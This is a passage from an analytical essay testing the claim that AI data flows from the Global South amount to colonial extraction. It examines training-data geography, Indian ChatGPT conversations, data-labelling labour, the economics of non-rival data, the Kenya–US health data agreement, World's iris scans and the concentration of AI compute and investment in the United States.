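Photographs of Africa used as training data may also come from foreigners. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) examined location-tagged photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that is a common source of training images. Judging by the home locations in photographers' profiles, foreigners had taken most of the African photographs they analysed, while locals had taken most of those from the European countries used for comparison. If a tourist from Hamburg photographs a market in Kampala, copyright law would normally treat the tourist as the picture's owner. Under Ricaurte's broad notion of data, which covers bodies and environments, the traders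 are also a source, so the picture counts as extraction from Uganda even though no Ugandan uploaded it.

### Left out and exploited at once?

These figures weigh against the claim that data from the South made AI companies rich. If a developer divided its revenue in proportion to the captions, Africa would receive 3.8%. If it used the count of builders instead, Africa and South America together would receive less than 0.2%. An American developer could probably delete every page from both continents without making its English-language products noticeably worse at most of what American customers pay for.

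Critics often complain that AI development both excludes the Global South and extracts from it. Oyemike and colleagues cite the theory that information extracted from the South fuels innovation in the North, then say that people in the South are underrepresented in the sources behind many training corpora. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) finds that 27% of languages with substantial numbers of speakers barely appear in the digital sources that models learn from, and argues that AI development nevertheless relies on digital labour concentrated in the South.

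The complaints of exclusion and extraction are compatible if they concern different data. A country can be nearly absent from the public web and still supply many private conversations or a lot of paid work. The evidence for extraction then has to come from those conversations or that work, and figures on the geography of web text can't support both complaints. Even without extraction, exclusion does harm. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* describes a loop in which models handle a language badly, its speakers switch to another language online, and the next model has even less text in the first language to learn from.

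### Conversations and posts

Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media. Private chats with AI models are not on the public web at all, and many of the people who write them live in the South. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* estimates that roughly one person in six uses AI, and that the share is 10.6 percentage points higher in the Global North than in the Global South. If about four-fifths of the world's people live in the South, those figures imply that about 15% of Southerners and 25% of Northerners use AI, and that around 70% of all users are in the South because so many more people live there. That total includes China, whose users mostly use Chinese models.

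Microsoft reports that AI adoption grew almost twice as fast in the North as in the South during 2025. *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (Southern, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), reports that ChatGPT is growing fastest in Africa and Asia and that most active users on consumer plans now use languages other than English. These findings can both be true because Microsoft measures the percentage of people who use AI, and a country that goes from 2% to 4% doubles its users while falling further behind one that goes from 30% to 35%. The share of users who use languages other than English is also a loose proxy for use in the South, since it includes users of German and Japanese.

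India is the clearest case. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that more than 100 million people there used ChatGPT every week. In November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026), the head of OpenAI's Indian business said that India had more weekly users than any other country and twice as many as in January, though he gave no new total.

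Low prices helped ChatGPT gain users in India. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a plan for less than $5 a month. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026), it then offered a free year of the plan to Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025. OpenAI's terms at the time allowed it to train on conversations from consumer plans such as Go unless the user switched this off, but exempted business customers by default.

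OpenAI's free trial in India looks like an ordinary attempt to win customers. EconoTimes reports that the company now sees its challenge as turning Indian users into paying subscribers, which fits that explanation. OpenAI may also have been buying Indian conversations at less than $60 per person per year. A company that trains on conversations by default gets the data whichever motive it had.

If 100 million Indians each typed 200 words a week to AI models, they would produce about a trillion words a year. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* puts the Common Crawl web archive at more than 100 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads, so a year of this typing would equal around 1% of the archive. That share is modest, but conversations contain information that web pages mostly lack, such as what people want from a model, which answers they reject and how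 they rephrase a question that failed. Oyemike and colleagues surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and about half of those they could classify reported cultural or linguistic problems with the systems. Users cope by rewording their questions or switching to more standard English. Unless they have opted out, the developer gets a free record of where its product falls short.

Outsiders do not know what share of conversations OpenAI trains on or how much they improve its models. The company publishes rankings of countries by messages sent per person, but these do not show how much each country contributes in total. Of the data flows from the South, conversations are the most likely to be both large and valuable, but they have the least public evidence about their value.

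The data may not cross a border. 杨 reports that customers can reach OpenAI's models through an Amazon service that processes requests inside India, and that OpenAI has agreed to use Indian data centres run by a subsidiary of Tata Consultancy Services. Conversations handled this way could stay in India while an American company decides what to do with them, much like the South African user records on Google's machines in Johannesburg.

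Social media posts raise the same issue, but the collection is older and larger. Meta holds years of posts and photographs from Brazilians, Indians and Nigerians. In 2024, Brazil's data protection authority temporarily suspended the company's use of Brazilians' data for AI training. A public audit cannot count such records because only the platform has them.

### Paid labelling

Training data also comes from people who draw boxes around pedestrians in traffic images, transcribe recordings or check a system's output. The evidence of a flow from South to North is strongest for this part of the supply chain. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) studied such workers in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France between 2018 and 2023, using nearly 2,000 questionnaires and some 270 interviews. Antonio Casilli had previously warned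 against calling every unequal relation neocolonial.

The Venezuelan workers were mostly young men, and more than half had degrees, often in engineering or computing. Inflation had destroyed the value of local wages, so tasks paid in dollars were attractive even at low rates, and they were the main source of income for three-quarters of the workers. Some started very early in the morning to match US clients' hours. In Brazil, almost two-thirds of the workers were women, and most combined the work with other income. Workers in Madagascar were usually employed by small local companies that served French technology firms. Their pay was better and more secure than in the informal economy, but about half of it depended on performance targets. The French clients also kept such tight control that there were few management posts for workers to move into.

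France had data workers too, about 260,000 by an earlier estimate, and more than one in five of those surveyed lived below the poverty line. They did tasks that required knowledge of French language and culture, which companies could not easily send abroad. The United States also has a large workforce. A 2018 study cited by Casilli and colleagues found that 75% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform that pioneered this kind of work, were American and 16% were Indian. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) cites the same study for the claim that less than 2% came from the Global South, which can be true only if India is not counted as part of the Global South.

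Casilli and colleagues conclude that most data work now comes from the Global South. They map its routes from Africa to Europe, from Latin America to the United States, and from South-East Asia westwards. They based the map on their own cases and earlier research, and it shows routes but not volumes. They think the link between Madagascar and France repeats an old colonial pattern, while Latin America's dependence on American clients has more to do with recent politics.

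Data labelling only partly fits the pattern of data flowing out of the Global South, because here the South exports labour. When somebody in Antananarivo labels photographs of Paris streets, the raw data travels from France to Madagascar and the processed data travels back. This reverses the copper and cotton trades, in which the South exports raw materials and imports finished goods. The worker has also agreed to the job and receives a wage, so the fair complaint is about how low the wage is and who keeps the rest of the money. Casilli and colleagues quote an average of $3.30 an hour for data workers worldwide, compared with $7.60 for freelancers on online platforms.

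Chan and colleagues go further, arguing that including more people from the Global South in data collection and labelling can continue colonial extraction, since it brings them in at the bottom without changing who makes decisions or who profits. They note that workers for the labelling company Samasource earned about $8 a day while the company made $19 million in 2019. But $19 million would pay 9,500 workers at that rate for 250 days a year, so whether the gap shows exploitation depends on the size of the workforce and the company's other costs. Their point about promotion is better supported, because the interviews in Madagascar later found the same lack of advancement.

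### The value of scarce languages

A small share of data could also matter a lot if it is in a language that is scarce in the rest of the training data. An extra million sentences of English add almost nothing to a model already trained on trillions of words. A million sentences of Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa, might determine whether the model can hold a conversation in Hausa. In such cases, average shares are a poor measure of the data's value.

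The argument is sound, but it applies more to future products than to the money developers have already made. If models have worked badly in Hausa for lack of text, then Hausa text cannot have earned their developers much. Once developers have more of it, much of the benefit may go to Hausa speakers, who get a tool they could not use before. The developers' gain depends on how much those speakers can pay.

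India may be the first place where scarce language data becomes valuable on a large scale. The head of OpenAI's Indian business told reporters that most Indians do not use English as their main language, and that the company's real focus is Hindi, the regional languages and voice. The public web has comparatively little text in many of those languages and even less recorded speech. A developer that wants to serve their speakers needs another source, and the cheapest is the conversations its existing Indian users have with its product.

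## Can copying data dispossess anyone?

The main objection to Ricaurte's third premise, that data flows dispossess the people and places the data comes from, is that the source still has the data after somebody copies it. A family that lost its field to a colonial settler could no longer plant it, but somebody who asks ChatGPT a question in Hindi still has the question after OpenAI stores a copy. Extraction can happen without any loss, because it concerns only the terms on which somebody took the data. Dispossession requires that the source lost something, and it is hard to say what a source loses when somebody copies its data.

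### A good that nobody uses up

Economists call data non-rival because one party can use it without using it up for others. Any number of companies can train software on the same million labelled images at once, whereas a kilogram of rice is gone once somebody eats it. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) works out the consequences of this property.

Their simplest model has N firms, each with its own product. The output of firm i is

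Y_i = D_i^η × L_i

where L_i is the firm's labour, D_i is the data it can use, and η measures how much data matters. Every sale also generates data, so the data available to the firm depends in turn on output:

D_i = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y_i

Here x is the share of its own data that the firm may use, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it may use, and α is the weight of its own data relative to theirs. To illustrate the mechanism with invented values, suppose there are 100 firms, α is 0.5, η is 0.05, and every firm uses all its own data. If the firms share nothing, the bracket equals 0.5. If they share everything, it equals 50.5, which is 101 times as much. Solving the two equations shows that copying one another's data raises the output of the same workers by a factor of 101^(0.05/0.95), or about 27%.

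On this view, restricting access to data wastes it. Jones and Tonetti expect firms to hoard data for fear that competitors will displace them, and they think strict government limits on its use could do more harm than the added privacy is worth. In one of their examples, software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer would work better if it could learn from every hospital's images, but a single hospital may gain too little from selling its own. Someone persuaded by this might advise a clinic in Nairobi to send its scans to every foreign laboratory that wants them.

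But the gains in the model come from many firms using the same data. In the flows that worry Ricaurte, one company takes a copy and keeps it from everyone else. Jones and Tonetti point out that excluding others is easier with data than with ideas, because companies can encrypt data, while ideas spread when engineers change jobs. The laboratories could let the clinic use the combined scans at almost no cost to themselves, but non-rivalry gives them no reason to.

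The model also describes identical firms in a single economy, so it can't show which country gets the gains. Jones and Tonetti leave out uses of data against the person it describes, such as an insurer refusing to cover someone with a high health risk. A commentary from the Center for Growth and Opportunity notes that their conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. The definition matters most for information that is valuable because others don't have it.

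### Three copies

If copying data can dispossess people, they must lose something other than the data itself, perhaps control over how others use it, privacy, exclusive access or bargaining power. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Roberts and Montoya, 2023) quotes a definition of Indigenous data sovereignty that lists rights to own, control, access and possess data. People whose data is copied still possess it, but they may no longer control how it is used.

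Copying data can harm its holder even when the holder keeps the original. For example, a foreign fleet might obtain a copy of the log in which a fishing cooperative in Senegal records where its boats catch the most. The log is non-rival, so the cooperative can still use it, but the fleet can now reach the best grounds first and take fish the cooperative would have caught. A wholesaler with a copy could also work out how much the cooperative has to sell on a given day and offer less. The cooperative would lose exclusive access to the log and some bargaining power, and both losses would cost it money. If a climate researcher copied the log instead, the cooperative would lose almost nothing.

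In the second case, a tractor manufacturer's sensors record soil moisture on farms in Zambia and send the readings to a server abroad that the farmers cannot use. Data is non-rival, but that doesn't help the farmers, who have no copy. They never had one before either, so they are no worse off than before the sensors arrived. They are only worse off than they would be if the company sent them the readings, which would cost it very little. Calling this dispossession relies on the second comparison, which requires some reason why the farmers were entitled to the readings.

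*Between Knowledge and Value*, an essay by Gray for the website E-International Relations, draws on Robert Nichols's study of property, which argues that dispossession can turn a thing into property in the act of transferring it. Nobody owned the soil readings until the company stored them behind a password. On this account, showing that the farmers were dispossessed doesn't require proof that they owned the readings first. That seems right, but it doesn't settle who should own the readings now, since the company paid for the sensors and the farmers supplied the soil.

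In the third case, a company copies voice messages from Wolof speakers without asking, trains a speech recogniser on them, and gives the speakers a free dictation tool that they use every day. The speakers have lost control over their recordings, and some privacy if anyone listened, but overall they may well be better off. The company has still wronged them, much as a neighbour who borrows a car without permission wrongs its owner even if he returns it with a full tank. Because the company extracted data without making the speakers poorer, the case supports a complaint about consent but counts against Ricaurte's claim that dispossession produces poverty, which the fishing log supports much better.

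Because data can be copied, losing control of it is also unusually hard to reverse. When a government returns land, everyone can see who farms it afterwards. But a company that promises to delete recordings may keep another copy, and the people recorded have no good way to check.

### Free services as payment

Even if people lose something when companies copy their data, they may have received fair compensation. Jones and Tonetti write in a column that, in exchange for Gmail, users give Google, among other things, exclusive rights to the data they provide. If so, whether the exchange is fair depends on what users get in return.

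In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) estimated how much ten digital services are worth to their users. They asked 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a random sum between $5 and $100. Each answer had a 2% chance of taking effect, and the team paid 113 people. Of those offered $5, 81% refused, as did 24% of those offered $100. The median user wanted $31, with national medians ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. Many respondents also picked the best and worst options from short lists, which allowed the team to value nine other services, including WhatsApp and Google Search, relative to Facebook. The ten services were worth a total of $2.52 trillion a year across the 13 countries by this estimate, or about 6% of their combined GDP.

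Users in poorer countries gained more relative to their income. As a share of GDP per person, the value of the ten services fell by 2.09 percentage points with each additional $10,000 of GDP per person. This is probably because a search engine is free everywhere, so a poor user gets much the same product as a rich one.

This is decent evidence that users value what they get, but weaker evidence about the Global South. The study included only one Latin American country, Mexico, and none from Africa or South Asia. The 2.09 figure gives more weight to countries with more Facebook users. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted all countries equally, the slope shrank to 1.11 points and was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Five of the eight authors worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the research.

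The question may also inflate the value, because each person considered leaving Facebook while their friends stayed. Someone might want $31 to do that and still be happy if everyone left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some answers may reflect digital addiction, and that the services can harm people other than the user.

Users can gain from Facebook and still get an unfair share of the benefits, just as a miner may prefer a badly paid job to no job and still be paid unfairly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put Facebook's value to users in the 13 countries at $246 billion a year in one passage of their study and $284 billion in another. Either figure is more than twice Meta's worldwide advertising revenue of $115 billion. On these figures, users keep most of the benefit, so the complaint that Facebook pays too little for their data looks weak, at least in the countries surveyed.

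The complaint about the terms of the exchange is stronger. Google could probably run Gmail without exclusive rights to what it learns from users, and Jones and Tonetti argue that this exclusivity holds back competition. A free service also compensates only the people who use it. A free email account does nothing for traders in Kampala whom a tourist photographs, or for a patient whose health ministry shares hospital data with another government.

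### The Kenya–United States health agreement

Kenya's government made a deal of the last kind in December 2025, a five-year health agreement to which the United States committed $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). The money was for preventing and treating diseases such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and was to replace programmes run largely by the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration had dismantled earlier that year.

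A separate data-sharing agreement was to last seven years. People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* quotes some of its clauses. Three analyses examine its weaknesses: *Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2026), *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026) and JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026). The terms and main objections below are sorted by the kind of loss.

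| Possible loss | Protection in the agreements | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Kenya keeps sole ownership, Kenyan law prevails, and the US may use the data only for the health programme | Kenya has no clear way to check how the US uses the data or to enforce deletion |
| Privacy | Kenya withholds identifiable records as far as practical | Somebody could identify patients by combining datasets |
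| Gains from use | Publications need Kenyan co-authors, and separate agreements will divide other benefits | Kenya would have to negotiate its share case by case, later on |
| Bargaining power | Kenya may restrict access if the US cuts funding | The duty to share data lasts two years longer than the funding |

Maleche and colleagues describe Kenya's position as ownership without control. Two of the three work at KELIN, a Kenyan health-rights organisation critical of the deal. Their objection is the most convincing, because a government gains little from a right to forbid some use of data if it cannot find out when that use happens.

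The critics disagree about what the agreement prohibits. Munga and Mosero write that it contains no binding limits on secondary uses, such as training AI models or pharmaceutical research. Maleche and colleagues say that it expressly prohibits any use outside the health programme, and the clauses reported by People Daily support their reading. Accounts also differ on which data the agreement covers. Munga and Mosero say that it includes genetic data on pathogens, which can help companies develop vaccines. But the Kenyan government told Devex, a news service on international development, that it had not signed an agreement to share specimens. An American template had provided for 25 years of such sharing.

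The US embassy defended the deal by saying that Americans would see only aggregated data and that the agreement put in writing policies that had existed for years, Semafor reported. If that is true, the agreement mostly formalised an existing flow of data, and blocking the agreement would not undo Kenya's earlier data sharing.

Senator Okiya Omtatah and the Consumer Federation of Kenya went to court within days. According to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026), the federation argued that Kenyan courts and regulators would have no power to recall the data or oversee its use abroad. The High Court first suspended the data-sharing provisions. On 19 December, in *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary* (Kenya Law, 2025), it granted Omtatah's request to halt the whole framework.

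The government appealed. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal let the deal go ahead for the time being (Capital FM, 2026), and in October it set the suspension aside. According to allAfrica (2026), the judges said that patients who depended on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment could suffer irreparable harm. On 8 December 2026 the High Court declared both agreements void with immediate effect. According to KELIN (2026), Justice Patricia Nyaundi found that the government had concluded them without the public participation, transparency and accountability that the constitution requires. She refused the state's request to delay the ruling's effect by 30 days.

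Nyaundi objected that Kenya's own executive had bound Kenyans to a deal without consulting them, so the judgment fits poorly with the simple story of a Northern state dispossessing a Southern one. The executive's conduct is close to what Ricaurte, following González Casanova, describes as governments colonising their own populations.

The Court of Appeal's reasoning shows that Kenya's greatest weakness was its need for American money to treat HIV, which meant it could hardly bargain as an equal over data. That need weakened Kenya's position before any data moved under the agreement, so the deal is better evidence that dependence leads to data flows than of the reverse. Refusal was still possible. Munga and Mosero report that Zimbabwe rejected a similar deal over data sharing, while Zambia's negotiators questioned giving up to 25 years of data for five years of assistance.

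### World's iris scans

Kenya's dispute with World, formerly Worldcoin, is simpler because a company collected the data directly from individuals. World, which is linked to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to give them a digital identity and has offered them cryptocurrency for taking part. Munga and Mosero report that it collected biometric data from around 300,000 Kenyans before the authorities suspended its operations in 2023. In 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that the project had broken the Data Protection Act. The court barred the company from collecting or processing biometric data in the country and ordered it to delete everything it had collected from Kenyans.

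The people scanned could still use their eyes to unlock a phone or pass a border check, but they lost control over a record that, unlike a password, they can never replace if it leaks. They probably lost little bargaining power, since one iris scan among millions is worth too little for its owner to have demanded much for it.

Deletion is therefore a better remedy than a higher payment would have been, but it may be incomplete. JURIST's commentary warns that an AI system can retain sensitive attributes from health data after it loses access to the original records. If a company has already used scans to improve its recognition software, deleting the scans does not remove what the software learned from them.

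### What the colonial comparison adds

Both Kenyan disputes can be described in the ordinary terms of privacy law and public participation, so calling them colonial should explain something more. Couldry and Mejias think it explains why companies and governments feel entitled to the data. They cite the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who compares treating data as free to take with the colonial doctrine that land belonged to nobody. They also liken the promises that now accompany data collection, such as AI for social good, to the talk of progress and salvation that once justified taking land.

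This is a useful observation about attitudes that the economics of non-rival goods cannot provide. It applies to companies that copy the public web without asking, and perhaps to officials who promised health data to another country and explained the terms afterwards. It applies less well to the agreement's legal text, in which the United States accepted that the data belonged to Kenya, whereas colonial doctrines of empty land did not recognise the inhabitants as owners.

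Gray disputes the idea that data extraction has begun a new era of colonialism, arguing that colonial relations never went away and that colonies not only supplied resources but also served as places to test methods of government. Gray distinguishes dispossession from extraction partly by whom it targets. Companies and states take data unequally, exposing some groups to more surveillance and experiment and giving them less protection. Refugees, for example, have often been among the first people on whom aid organisations tried out biometric identification.

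Gray's version is easier to test than Couldry and Mejias's because it predicts a difference in treatment. World has scanned people in Germany and Spain as well as in Kenya, so scanning alone doesn't show that difference. It would be much stronger evidence if the company had asked for weaker consent in Nairobi than in Berlin, or had offered money mainly where people were poor.

Critics of the comparison with colonialism think it hides at least as much as it reveals. Kate Crawford worries that it obscures parts of historical colonialism, and Couldry and Mejias respond that it highlights the continuities. They regard physical force as only one colonial method among many. That may hold for colonial administration in quiet years, but conquest and slavery killed people on a scale that no data practice approaches. A definition of colonialism that treats this as a difference of method leaves out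 much of what made colonialism wrong.

The comparison can also draw attention away from local collectors. The JURIST commentary points out that Kenyan organisations which analyse health data with AI pose the same risks to privacy as the American agreement. If an employer identifies a patient from a leaked HIV record, the harm to the patient is the same whether the leak came from Nairobi or Washington. The collector's nationality can still affect bargaining power, because Kenyan courts can enforce a judgment against a Kenyan hospital far more easily than against the US government.

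The comparison has the most difficulty accounting for users' own choices. Half of the Facebook users surveyed wanted at least about $31 to leave for a month, and it would be condescending to assume they all misunderstand their own interests. Couldry and Mejias can answer that people make these choices within arrangements they had no part in designing, but this is equally true of users in rich countries such as Norway. The Kenyan health agreement differs because patients could not opt out by closing an account, and their government was negotiating over the money that paid for their medicine.

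## How wealth concentrates in a few firms and countries

A company that copies data may gain a great deal even if the source loses nothing. Ricaurte's second premise, which concerns these gains, is that a few industrialised countries and their firms hold most of the wealth, and that data flows from the South helped to put it there. Recent figures support a narrower version of the first claim, in which the wealth is mostly American, but the causal claim is less well supported.

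### From raw data to a product

The data value chain is the series of steps from collection through storage and analysis to a product that earns money. Financial apps in Kenya, often from American firms, are an example. UNCTAD notes that firms earn commissions on the apps' services and also use the apps to collect data for modelling their customers' risk. These models may matter as much to profits as the commissions. A firm with a million borrowers' repayment histories can price a loan for somebody who has never borrowed.

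Most of the value of data arises after collection, so UNCTAD warns that poorer countries could end up supplying raw data and then paying for what foreign companies learn from it. For instance, a Kenyan bank might buy credit scores that an American firm calculated from Kenyans' phone data.

UNCTAD presents the concentration of wealth in a few firms and countries as a risk, and its evidence that this has already happened is weak. It says the data leaving developing countries is mainly raw and goes mainly to the Global North, but its source for where the data goes is a McKinsey publication from 2014.

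The chain doesn't divide neatly into North and South either. UNCTAD places the United States and China at the centre as receivers of data. It lists the European Union, Japan and Britain as suppliers alongside India, Indonesia and sub-Saharan Africa, but adds that the rich suppliers are far better prepared to deal with their position. Rikap (2021), in *Socializing Data Value*, likewise counts "even Europe" among the regions that provide raw data and pay for the results.

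### From two leading countries to one

UNCTAD reported in 2021 that the United States and China together had half of the world's hyperscale data centres (the largest kind), 94% of AI start-up funding over the previous five years, 70% of the top AI researchers and almost 90% of the market value of the largest digital platforms.

Newer figures separate the two countries, and the gap between them is wide. The research group Epoch AI estimates who has the world's AI compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models. Its *Geopolitics of AI* covers where the chips are, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers who owns them. The investment figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the list of leading companies from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

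| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | about 71% (five firms alone) | just over 5% | under 24%, including other US firms |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $46.4 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 1,385 |
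| Leading listed AI companies by headquarters, end of 2025 | 11 | 2 | 4 |

The figures for China are probably too low. Epoch AI's ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of the country's compute. The private investment figures leave out state money, and Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. But adding the full $184 billion to China's private total since 2013 would still give less than half of the American private total.

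The phrase "a few industrialised countries" is too broad, because most rich countries have little of this wealth. India attracted $4.1 billion of private AI investment in 2025, more than Germany and almost four times as much as Japan, though this was about $3 per inhabitant, compared with about $840 in the United States. The four leading companies outside the United States and China are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and each has a specialised role in making chips.

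Wealth is just as concentrated among firms. According to UNCTAD, seven of the world's ten most valuable companies are now digital, and the top five digital multinationals' share of sales rose from 21% in 2017 to 48% in 2025. eTrade for all's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) reports UNCTAD's finding that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40% of private spending on research and development worldwide. That figure covers all industries, not only AI.

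### Why the leaders pull ahead

Economies of scale explain much of this concentration. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. A hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to train costs $100 per user with 10 million users and $2 per user with 500 million. The real sums are larger. The World Bank puts the hardware for one American supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, at more than $7 billion. It expects five American companies to make over $750 billion in capital investments in 2026, more than Argentina's GDP. A developer would face these costs even if it used no Southern data.

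Data matters more directly in a feedback loop, in which a popular product collects more data, its owner uses the data to improve it, and the better product attracts more users. Indians who use ChatGPT for free can add to OpenAI's wealth in this way. But the loop has not protected the leading AI developers very well. The World Bank counts at least 94 companies that developed foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build applications) between 2018 and 2024. It also notes that the top place in performance rankings has changed hands several times since early 2025. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had far less revenue than OpenAI at the start of 2024 but had nearly caught up by August 2026, when the two had combined annualised revenue of $105 billion. Catching up would have been very hard if the company with the most users always improved fastest.

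Compute gives its owners a more reliable advantage than data does, because only one company can use a chip at a time and the owner can charge for every hour. The source of a dataset may be paid once at most, because the buyer keeps a copy. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, so part of what a customer in Lagos pays for a chatbot goes to the owner of the data centre.

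Skilled researchers are also scarce, and Muldoon and Wu (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* that large Western companies have the money to hire them. The American lead in talent may not last. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the United States still has by far the most AI researchers, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

Intellectual property lets a company charge for something that would otherwise cost almost nothing to copy. The economist Cecilia Rikap calls the largest technology companies intellectual monopolies. *Big Tech knowledge predation and the implications for development* traces the phrase "intellectual monopoly capitalism" to a 2014 work by Pagano. According to Rikap, these companies monopolise important sources of data, turn them into intangible assets, and collect rents (income from controlling access to those assets).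 Her later book *The Rulers*, according to The Living Library, examines how they use AI and the cloud to control other businesses, whereas older monopolists tried to own every stage of production.

The law treats the two ends of the value chain differently. A Kenyan borrower usually has no property right in their repayment history, while the lender can keep its risk model secret and sue an employee who leaks it. For AI models, the monopoly has been less complete than Rikap's account suggests. More than half of the foundation models in the World Bank's count came out under some form of open licence, though the open share of notable new models has been falling since 2020.

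Tax rules influence which governments get a share of the profits. Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office or a factory. Having millions of users there does not count. If an American company earns $10 million from advertising to Ghanaians and runs the service from abroad, Ghana may collect little or no tax on the profit, even though Ghanaians were the audience and supplied the data. The United States may not collect that tax either, because the company may have assigned its software and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Some governments, including India's and Kenya's, have tried taxing foreign platforms' local revenue instead.

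### Ten countries and one firm

A country with valuable data can still earn very little from it by bargaining alone. Suppose that ten countries' data and one firm's compute together produce a value of 100, and that the data of any nine would produce 97. Once nine countries have signed, the tenth can withhold only the remaining 3, so the firm will pay it no more than that. The same is true of each country, so if they bargain separately, the ten can claim at most 30 in total and the firm keeps at least 70. If they bargain jointly, they can withhold the whole 100.

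The bloc would not get the full 100, because in this example its data is worth nothing without the firm's compute. If the bloc and the firm evenly split the value that would be lost without a deal, the bloc would get 50, or 5 per country. Under the same rule, countries bargaining separately would get 1.5 each.

The individual contributions are so small because the data overlaps. A lender can learn most of the same things from borrowers in Kenya as from borrowers in Ghana. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) formally models this overlap for a company that buys information from consumers and resells it. Because each person's data helps to predict others' behaviour, the company can pay less for it. As the number of consumers becomes large, the company captures the total value of the information.

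*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) concludes that people who produce information should bargain as groups. The proposal is mainly for journalists, researchers and artists, but also for communities. The argument applies to countries only under some demanding assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the firm has no other data. If it could produce 60 from American and European data alone, it would lose only 40 in a joint boycott, not much more than the 30 the ten countries could claim separately. The example also assumes that there is just one buyer, that governments can withhold their people's data, and that the firm has not already copied it. The last assumption is false for much of the public web.

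The bloc also has to hold together. Nine countries produce 97, an average of nearly 11 each. If each additional country adds less than the one before, the first to sign alone would be worth at least that average to the firm. The firm could offer that country 8, which is more than the 5 it would get if the bloc split evenly with the firm. The other nine would then have a weaker threat.

### Would the firms be poorer without Southern data?

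Even if the figures are right, data flows from the Global South may not be what concentrates wealth. The United States has far more compute, capital and talent than other countries, which seems enough to explain why the money is there too. Data from Africa and South America makes up a very small part of the public datasets that researchers have examined. India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country by November 2026, according to the head of OpenAI's Indian business, but it received only about 1% of the world's private AI investment in 2025.

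*Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure (2025)* adds a technical reason for doubt. When researchers estimate how much each data point improves a model's predictions, they find that a fraction of the data provides most of the benefit. Many contributors would therefore be owed almost nothing, yet they would have to hand over their data before anyone could calculate this.

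Ricaurte's defenders can reply that data and compute are complements, so it makes little sense to ask which created the wealth. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, Y = D^η × L, output Y is zero without data D, however much labour L the firm employs. But if η is again 0.05, losing half the data reduces output by only 3.4%, so data can be indispensable even though a little more or less of it barely changes output.

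This reply works well for data in general but much less well for Southern data, because in the same formula a firm that loses 5% of its data loses only about a quarter of 1% of its output. To defend the causal claim, someone would need to show that Southern data is hard to replace. That may be true of spoken Hindi for a company that wants Indian customers, but it is hardly true of English web pages.

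Another reply is that low pay for data reflects weak bargaining power, as in the ten-country example, and so isn't evidence that the data has low value. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch. Even at very low wages, it would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The estimate shows that the models depend on a great deal of unpaid work, but it is a poor measure of what that work is worth to developers, who would never have commissioned most of it at that price. It also includes no separate figure for the South.

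An experiment could help distinguish weak bargaining from low value. A developer would train the same model several times, leaving out one country's data each time, and then once more without any Southern data. If the last version sold about as well as the original, the data was worth little to the business. If leaving out any single country hardly mattered but leaving out all of them did serious damage, weak bargaining would be the better explanation. Testing only one country at a time would miss this. In the ten-country example, each such test would show a loss of just 3.

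A price rise would also help show why pay is low. Suppose data workers in Madagascar unionised and doubled their rates. If their French clients kept buying the same amount, weak bargaining had been keeping pay down. If the clients stopped buying such work altogether, it was probably worth little more to them than they had been paying. But if they moved the work to another poor country, that would show only that the workers were easy to replace.

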